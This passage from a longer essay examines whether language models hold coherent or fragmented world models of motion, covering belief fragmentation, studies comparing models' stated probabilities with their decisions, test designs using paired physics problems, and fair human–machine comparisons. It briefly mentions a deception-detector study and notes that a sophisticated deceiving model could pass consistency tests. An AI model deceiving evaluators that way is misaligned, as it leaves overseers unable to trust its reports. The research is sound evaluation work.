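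*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes such people with an "access table", which lists the information a person can use in each condition. In its example, Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H if he hears her name, but he cannot name her if he is asked who lives in 23-H. A table for a physics student might look like this.

| Condition | Information the student uses |
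|---|---|
| Asked to state Newton's first law | A moving body keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it |
| Asked about a ball on a string that breaks | The ball goes straight |
| Asked about a ball leaving a curved tube | The ball keeps curving |

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) extends the idea to choices by giving each condition its own set of probabilities. A fragmented agent's choices can then make sense within each condition, even if no single set of probabilities would explain them all.

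Fragmentation may also be useful. Elga and Rayo cite Egan's 2008 suggestion that creatures with senses like ours might need it. Our senses sometimes mislead us but produce beliefs immediately, and a mistaken belief presumably does less harm if it affects only part of what we do.

### The view that belief requires coherence

An access table with a separate row for every question would fit anyone's answers, even ones chosen by coin toss. Elga and Rayo therefore want conditions narrow enough to capture what a person does but broad enough to describe it systematically.

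Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments is empty. Defenders of fragmentation say that people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But an active fragment, Norby argues, is just one that is guiding behaviour, so the claim means only that people act on a belief when they act on it. Psychologists can discover what brings a belief to mind, such as a picture or the first letters of a name. Once they have, Norby says, we can predict behaviour from those discoveries, and the fragments add nothing. A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but not about spiders, even if the same part of memory stores both.

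Norby contrasts fragmentation with what he calls the classical view, that people who believe something act as if it were true across a wide range of circumstances. This range distinguishes believing something from going along with it. For example, if someone says "the man with the gold tooth stole my hat", you may talk as if the tooth were gold to keep the conversation moving, although you know it isn't.

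This distinction is especially hard to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so their apparent beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals do. A model's answer that the ball will curve may be a response to a cue in the question.

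According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can attribute beliefs correctly only if we respect norms of coherence and rationality. On this view, a system that contradicted itself enough about motion would have no beliefs about it. But if we required a high degree of coherence, many physics students would have no such beliefs either. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but tends to act as if they were not. He calls this an "in-between" case, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it.

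Whether a system has a world model does not depend much on what we mean by "belief", and the working definition of a world model does not mention it. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) tell readers who want to reserve "belief" for more respectable states to substitute "information", because anyone who thinks the mind uses stored information must still ask how it is organised.

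The best answer to Norby's charge of triviality is that a fragment holds several ideas together, so the answers that follow from those ideas should occur together. If a question about a tube triggers the impetus belief, the system should draw a curve, predict that the curve will straighten as the impetus fades, and predict that a faster ball will behave in a related way. Separately cued memories give no reason to expect this pattern, so Norby is right about any system whose answers don't show it.

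Another rival explanation is that an agent has one undivided body of information but fails to process all of it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes this from fragmentation. Egan describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off his television, went upstairs to check his email on a computer that he knew also needed mains power. That knowledge may have been in a different fragment, or he may not have thought for long enough. More time to reason would probably have helped in either case, so both explanations could also fit a language model that stops contradicting itself when it reasons for longer.

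### Do a language model's stated beliefs predict its choices?

One way to find out what someone believes is to compare what they say with what they do. A chatbot does both in text, but researchers can still ask it for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four medical tasks on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. It tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on 200 cases per task, with each case repeated five times. Each model first gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In a new conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

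If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its decision, the decision should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and diagnoses 50 of them. If 45% of those 50 are really ill, but only 15% of the others, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its probabilities. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test to some degree. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5 or 6% for the others.

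Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved steadily towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on the fever task. The other six results were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the probability rose.

These failures do not show that the models had one belief for talking and another for deciding. If a stated probability and a decision are both noisy reports of the same belief, each will contain some information that the other lacks. Passing would not prove that a model had the belief, either. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that chose its probabilities and decisions at random would pass the first test, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass both.

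In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allowed for noise. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate questions, giving one probability, two rougher estimates and 13 decisions.

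The researchers then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. In their formula, the probability P of saying yes to a particular decision is given by

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β can differ from one decision to another, and together they set how strong the belief must be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

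For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ranked two cases with different answers about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. In the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

The researchers posed the same decision problem in different forms. One was a bet that wins r points or loses one, which is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1/(r + 1), or 20% when r = 4. In other versions, they told the model to act if the probability was above 20%, or that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to act in the other versions, while the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was close to consistent. A weaker model could therefore make contradictory decisions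 while holding the same belief throughout, because it applied a higher threshold to bets.

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which should have improved the predictions if a model had separate beliefs for different kinds of question. The predictions did not noticeably improve, which is evidence against fragmentation between ways of answering, at least for these tasks. But all 16 questions about a case used the same description of it, so the study could not detect a model that treats strings and tubes differently. Consistency is also not evidence of a detailed world model, because a simple score based on a patient's age and blood pressure would lead to consistent estimates and decisions without representing a kidney.

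A model can also reach different beliefs in different conversations. In an experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote several passages of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage the model had written. Two contradictory answers from separate chats may therefore each be stable within their own chat, as in the earlier example of a model with two belief systems.

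Researchers could apply the same method to physics by asking a model about many balls leaving strings, tubes and hoses. The model would state the probability of a straight path, bet on it and choose where to place a target. If a separate probability for each kind of device predicted new answers better than a single probability for all devices, that would be evidence of a fragmented world model.

### Five criteria

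Researchers who suspect a fragmented model should say what the fragments are before they test it. An access table with 20 rows can fit any set of answers to 20 questions, but it can't be used to predict the answer to a twenty-first. The five criteria below are useful only if researchers specify the fragments first.

*The errors follow identifiable cues.* Someone who knows the proposed cues, such as whether a ball is on a string or in a tube, should be able to predict which new questions the system will get wrong. The case for a fragmented model is weaker if errors are equally common whatever the cue, or if the researchers have to invent another cue after each surprise. The orbit network's five formulas for gravity fail this test because no cue distinguished them.

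*Answers are stable within a class of situations.* A system with an idea about strings should give the same answer when the string is longer or the ball is red. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents, whose responses should stay the same under irrelevant edits and change under relevant ones, but it reports no results. If a system predicts a straight path in 60% of string problems and 55% of tube problems, and its answers vary widely within both groups, there is little reason to think it has a separate idea about strings. Stability is not enough by itself, because a lookup table would also give stable answers.

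*Competence extends to new cases in the class.* Suppose a system answers 50 new string problems with three options each. Guessing would get about 17 right, so a score of 45 would show that the system can do more than guess, while 18 would suggest that its earlier success came from memory. A fragment also has to be reliable in some situations. The impetus belief qualifies because it gives good predictions for a cart on a carpet. The Othello network that learned a second game in which discs disappear also qualifies, since it did well in typical games and failed only in rare ones. An idea that gave wrong predictions everywhere could still be a consistent misconception, but not a partial model in the sense used here.

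*The system uses an internal variable to produce its answers.* If a probe can read the direction of a ball on a string, but altering that direction in the network does not change the predicted path, that is evidence against a fragment. If the same alteration works equally well for strings and tubes, the network has one shared representation of direction, and any fragmentation must be in the rules it applies. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence against a fragment, because researchers may have looked for the wrong variable, as they first did with the colours of Othello discs. Researchers usually cannot run this test on people or on models whose internal activity they cannot see, so they must rely on the other four criteria in those cases.

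*A simpler account predicts the answers less well.* Researchers can train a basic classifier to predict a system's answers, right or wrong, from the words in the questions. If it predicts 85% of the answers to new questions and the proposed fragments predict 86%, the fragments are not worth adding. The two accounts will often make the same predictions, because questions about things on strings usually contain the word "string". To separate them, researchers could describe a ball whirling on a dog's lead, or a ball leaving a tube beside a parcel tied with string. A system with an idea about things on strings should apply it to the ball on the lead and not to the ball from the tube, while a system that only associates an answer with the word "string" would do the opposite.

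A system that meets only the criteria about cues and stability may just have memorised answers. The most important evidence is success on new cases that the word-based classifier cannot predict, because a lookup table cannot succeed on them.

### What pairs of problems can show

Isomorphic problems are a natural way to look for fragments. Suppose researchers write 200 pairs. In each pair, a ball flies off when its string breaks in one problem and leaves a curved tube in the other. The ball's speed and the radius of its path are the same in both. A language model answers each problem once, in a separate chat, by choosing a straight path, a path that continues the circle or a path that bends outwards.

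Suppose that it chooses these 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If every answer is an independent draw with those probabilities, the two answers in a pair match with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

So 38% of pairs should match by chance. With 200 pairs, luck would usually keep the figure between about 31% and 45%.

If 70% of pairs match, something common to both problems is affecting the answers. The model may have one theory, right or wrong, that it applies to both devices. It could also always prefer the first option listed, which would produce matches if the order of options is the same within each pair but varies between pairs. Fragments that depend on speed would produce matches too, because the two balls in a pair move equally fast. High agreement between strings and tubes is therefore evidence only against fragments that separate strings from tubes.

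Guessing would produce a match rate near 38%, but a strong pattern can produce the same rate. If 66% of the pairs with gently curved tubes match, only 10% of those with coiled tubes do, and there are equal numbers of each, the overall rate is (66% + 10%)/2 = 38%. The model would then be treating coiled tubes differently from gently curved ones, which only the separate rates would show.

Agreement well below 38% is the most interesting result because guessing cannot easily explain it. Suppose the model's choices for strings are 90% straight, 5% continuing the circle and 5% outwards, while for tubes they are 10%, 55% and 35%. The averages over both devices are still 50%, 30% and 20%, but the chance that the string and tube answers match is now 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.35, or 13.5%. The model has a strong tendency for each device, and the two tendencies differ, as they would if its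 world model were fragmented. A preference for the first option could also cause low agreement if the researchers listed the options in a different order for tubes.

The calculation also shows that an agreement figure can easily mislead. Someone who calculated chance agreement from the separate figures for strings and tubes would expect 13.5%, observe 13.5%, and correctly report that the answers agreed no more than chance would predict. But they would miss the evidence of fragmentation, which is the difference between the choices for strings and the choices for tubes. For the same reason, repeating one pair of questions many times in separate chats shows only how often each answer is given to each question.

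Researchers also need to know how often a system repeats its answer when given an identical question. If it does so only 60% of the time, and its answers about strings and tubes match 58% of the time, then fragmentation explains almost none of the mismatch. Knowing the repeat rate would also make Ranney's results on the pendulum bob and the trapeze artist easier to interpret. The table shows what we would expect under each account, assuming that a fragmented model contains different ideas about strings and tubes and that a system with no model has memorised some answers.

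| | Correct model with noise | One wrong theory | Fragmented model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different string problems | Match about as often as repeats of one question | Match about as often as repeats | Match about as often as repeats | Match less often than repeats |
| A string problem and a tube problem | Match about as often as repeats | Match about as often as repeats | Match much less often than repeats | Match less often than repeats |
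| Most common answer | Right for both | Wrong for both | Right for one device, wrong for the other | No reliable pattern on new problems |

Even this design can lead to the wrong conclusion. If a fragmented model's ideas about strings and tubes both happened to predict a straight path, it would look like a correct model with noise, and only questions about other situations, such as bombs falling from planes, would show that it was fragmented. A system that had only learned to associate "string" with "straight" and "tube" with "curved" would look fragmented until someone asked it about the dog's lead.

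## How far does the comparison with people hold?

Many people draw a curved path for a ball leaving a curved tube, yet hardly anyone concludes that people have no model of motion. It seems inconsistent to conclude this about a machine because it makes the same mistake. But people have bodies and a lifetime of handling moving objects, which a language model lacks, so the human error may not be a good reason to discount the model's.

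### The case for a human baseline

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is how well they show it on a particular occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the right form. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers neglect this distinction when they compare people with machines. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they look longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

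People also tend to judge other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability, which Buckner (2021) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar carer's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. Critics complain that nobody can tell why a neural network gave its answer, but people's explanations of their own choices are unreliable too. When experimenters secretly swap the option someone chose for another, most people readily explain why they chose the one they were handed.

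*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard in research on grammar, where people's slips don't count against their competence but a network's do. The equivalent mistake in physics is to measure a language model against Newton's laws and assume that people would have matched them. A fair comparison would either discount slips for both people and models, or test both in matched conditions and count the slips of both.

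In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) identify two biases against machines. The first is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something irrelevant to that competence may have caused it. The second is dismissing a machine's method because people don't use it. For example, a network that has learned a general way to add numbers can add, even if no person adds that way.

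Researchers could excuse any failure by blaming performance, so they should name the obstacle and check that the failure shrinks when they remove it. Firestone describes cases where the failure did not shrink. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar. Nine image-recognition networks could tell whether one shape enclosed another but were near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Neither limited visual acuity nor a restricted choice of answers explained this. Those networks are old, but the result shows how a fair test can confirm a difference from people.

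### What a fair comparison matches

People and AI systems should get similar instructions and practice before they are compared. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. Examples need more care in physics, because three worked problems about balls going straight could reveal the answer to a fourth. It would be safer to demonstrate the format with questions about something else, such as melting ice.

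People and models can also get different feedback. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), both had to pick the right abstract shape in repeated trials. The models were shown the correct answer to every previous trial, but people who chose wrongly were told only that they were wrong.

A model can fail a test of something it knows because of the format in which it has to answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Hu and Frank tested a model's grammar in two ways. They asked it which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, and they compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same point about base models, which may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs only because they cannot answer in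 the required form.

Limiting the options can also make an answer look stranger than it is. Some image-recognition networks label patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Similarly, when GPT-5.2 was asked about the pendulum in free fall, none of the options matched its own answer.

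A model's answer can also depend on how long it is allowed to compute. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that could repeat its internal calculation as often as the researchers allowed. It had to say what was too big when someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Someone who tested it only with few repetitions might have concluded that it did not know how things fit inside each other.

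*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) comes closer to a matched design. It gave 50 people and a range of models the same instructions for a game lasting 2 to 15 rounds, although people played a graphical version and the models played a text version. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded people at inference but not at sampling.

The human figures need as much care as the machine's. For example, mistakes on the question about forces on a swinging pendulum have become much rarer since 1990, so the same model could look better than the original students and worse than recent ones. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for collecting human figures.

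### Evidence from action

Someone who draws the wrong path for a ball can usually still catch it. A model that only produces text has little such record of physical skill, so its wrong answer may be most of what we know about how well it understands motion. This is a good objection to using human errors as evidence that a machine has a world model. But those errors are still a counterexample to the claim that a system with a world model always gives consistent answers.

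Robot control and video prediction could supply some of the missing evidence. But a robot that watches a ball all the way into its grip may be following a simple visual rule, as a baseball outfielder can. Hiding part of the ball's path would make the test more informative. Suppose a ball leaves a tube that lies flat and curves with a radius of half a metre, and a screen hides the next 40 centimetres straight ahead. The ball will reappear directly ahead if it goes straight, but would reappear 20 centimetres to one side if it continued around the circle (0.5 − √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.2 metres). A robot that has to position its gripper in advance must predict where the ball will come out, and so must a video model that has to show it reappearing.

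Success with many new speeds and curves would be good evidence that the system tested can predict motion. But if one network moves a robot's arm and a separate language model answers questions, the arm's success is not evidence about the language model. A network that did both could be compared more closely with the students who placed a bucket well but drew the wrong path.

### Knowing the law and misapplying it

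Even people who can explain the physics correctly make mistakes like drawing a curve. This matters for the comparison because a language model can recite Newton's first law, which makes its mistake seem worse than that of a student who has never studied mechanics. *Large Language Models and Knowledge in Pieces as Epistemological Laboratories* (Girani, 2026), a master's thesis in physics education, discusses an interview that diSessa and Sherin published in 1998. A student called J correctly explained that gravity was the only force on a ball thrown upwards. When the interviewer drew her attention to the top of the path, she added a second force from the hand, which opposed gravity until it ran out.

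A language model may likewise contain a sound rule and fail to follow it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe evidence that models can form a general procedure for syllogisms, but that their knowledge of the world can override it. In the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but does not follow, since dogs also need water and are not flowers. People also tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion.

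The objection is still partly right, because a language model can reproduce the wording of a famous law from its training text without being able to use it. A correct statement of the law is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. A fair comparison would require measuring how often people and models misapply a law they have just stated correctly. J's interview shows that people do this, but not how often.

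### Similar errors with different causes

A person and a machine might both say that the ball will curve, the person because of a belief in impetus and the machine because it misread the drawing. The difference in cause doesn't matter if the human error serves only as a counterexample. But if we use the rate at which people contradict themselves to estimate how often a machine with a world model would do so, the estimate is good only if similar things make both inconsistent.

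Further similarities between people and language models can strengthen the case for a shared cause. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the models less confident on the logic problems that people took longer to answer. Unrelated causes would be less likely to produce this pattern than to produce a few matching errors. But familiar subjects could be easier for both people and models, however they reason.

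Different errors can also hide a similarity. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Firestone describes how networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, until Funke and colleagues chose patches that suited the networks and found the same collapse. Researchers who look for fragments in a language model's physics could make a similar mistake if they test only the contrasts that affect people, such as strings and tubes. The model might treat strings and tubes alike but distinguish between problems by a feature that no person would notice.

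### Knowledge in pieces and language models

Girani's thesis, which is theoretical and reports no new experiments, compares diSessa's knowledge-in-pieces account of human reasoning with an account of how language models produce answers. Girani finds that neither account needs a general theory stored in advance to explain coherent answers. In these accounts, people's answers come from p-prims that a situation triggers, while language models' answers come from calculations over tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Girani compares the roles of p-prims and tokens but does not claim that tokens are p-prims.

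Comparing p-prims to tokens doesn't help determine whether a model's physics is fragmented, because every language model processes tokens, including one that answered every physics question consistently. A closer match for a p-prim would be something the network has learned and uses only in some situations, like the local rules in the Othello network.

Knowledge in pieces describes sensitivity to context better. DiSessa distinguishes how readily a situation triggers an idea from how well the idea survives further thought. In J's case, the question about the top of the path triggered the idea of a force from the hand. Researchers could test for this distinction in a language model by comparing its quick answers with its answers after long reasoning. GPT-5.2's mistake about the falling pendulum disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. In diSessa's terms, the mistaken idea was readily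 triggered but did not survive further thought. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that the model contained such an idea.

Girani also contrasts students' errors, which often come from applying a sensible idea in the wrong place, with language models' false statements, which show the gap between plausible text and reliable knowledge. But some model errors are like the students'. For example, GPT-5.2 took "comoving" in its specialised sense and applied sound physics to a question that used the word differently.

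Girani sees experience as the main difference between people and language models. People form p-prims by pushing, lifting and watching things, while a language model encounters only data about the world. Girani calls this limit structural and concludes that language models lack understanding in the human sense. The thesis is less clear about whether they have world models. Girani writes in one passage that they arrive at a world model through the traces of experience in language, and in another that they lack one.

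Millière and Buckner discuss an argument that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model to represent the world. On this view, an internal state represents something if training kept it because it carried useful information about that thing. Later training rewards factually accurate answers, so it could preserve a state that tracks a ball's direction. One weakness is that this training often relies on people's ratings, and raters who believed in impetus would reward answers that give the ball a curved path.

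This argument concerns representation, and Girani could accept it while still denying that the model understands. Girani's account of understanding includes stability. In diSessa's theory, an expert's concept has wide "span" if it works in many contexts, and good "alignment" if it gives consistent results across them. For example, an expert looks for the same forces on a ball whether it is on a string, in a tube or in the air. Researchers can test both properties from a system's answers. A language model that passed would be stable in this sense, and experience would be the only part of Girani's account of human understanding that it still lacked.

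A known weakness of diSessa's theory also carries over with its vocabulary. The theory often cannot predict which p-prim a new situation will trigger, so a careless researcher could use it to explain any contradiction in a language model's answers after the fact. Researchers can at least ask a model the same question thousands of times, which they could never do with J.

### Having a model and being reliable

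Knowing that people make the same mistakes as a piece of software does not help a hospital or factory decide whether to rely on the software. Buckner separates the question of why a system gave an answer from the question of when to trust it, and accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of networks than of people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. Whether a system has a world model is a separate question, and its answer can differ from the one about reliability.

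Suppose steel balls leave five curved tubes in a factory at a fixed speed, and a machine has to move a cup to catch each one. One machine stores the right cup position for each tube. It misses one ball in 10,000 but has no model of how the balls move. Another machine has a simple world model. It estimates each ball's direction from a blurry camera image and extends a straight line from the end of the tube. Its estimates are so rough that it misses 400 balls in 10,000, so the factory should buy the first machine.

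Then the engineers replace one tube with another that points in a new direction. If a fifth of the balls pass through the new tube, the first machine now misses about 2,000 in 10,000, while the second still misses about 400. The engineers can improve the first machine by adding an entry to its table, but the second needs a better camera, so knowing which kind of machine they have also helps them repair it.

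A real network has had a problem like the second machine's. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. It developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until later training removed them. In the meantime, the network did worse on new sums than it would have using the general method alone.

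We can test a system's reliability without knowing how it works internally. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source, whether or not it understands them. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result applies only to cases like those in the test.

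People are still a useful standard for deciding whether to use a system, but the comparison should be with those who would otherwise do the job, with their usual tools and colleagues. If two inspectors each miss 5% of faults independently, together they will miss only 0.25%, but two copies of a model that always overlooks the same 5% will still miss 5%. GPT-5.1 failed a few of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions every time, so asking it again would not have caught those errors.
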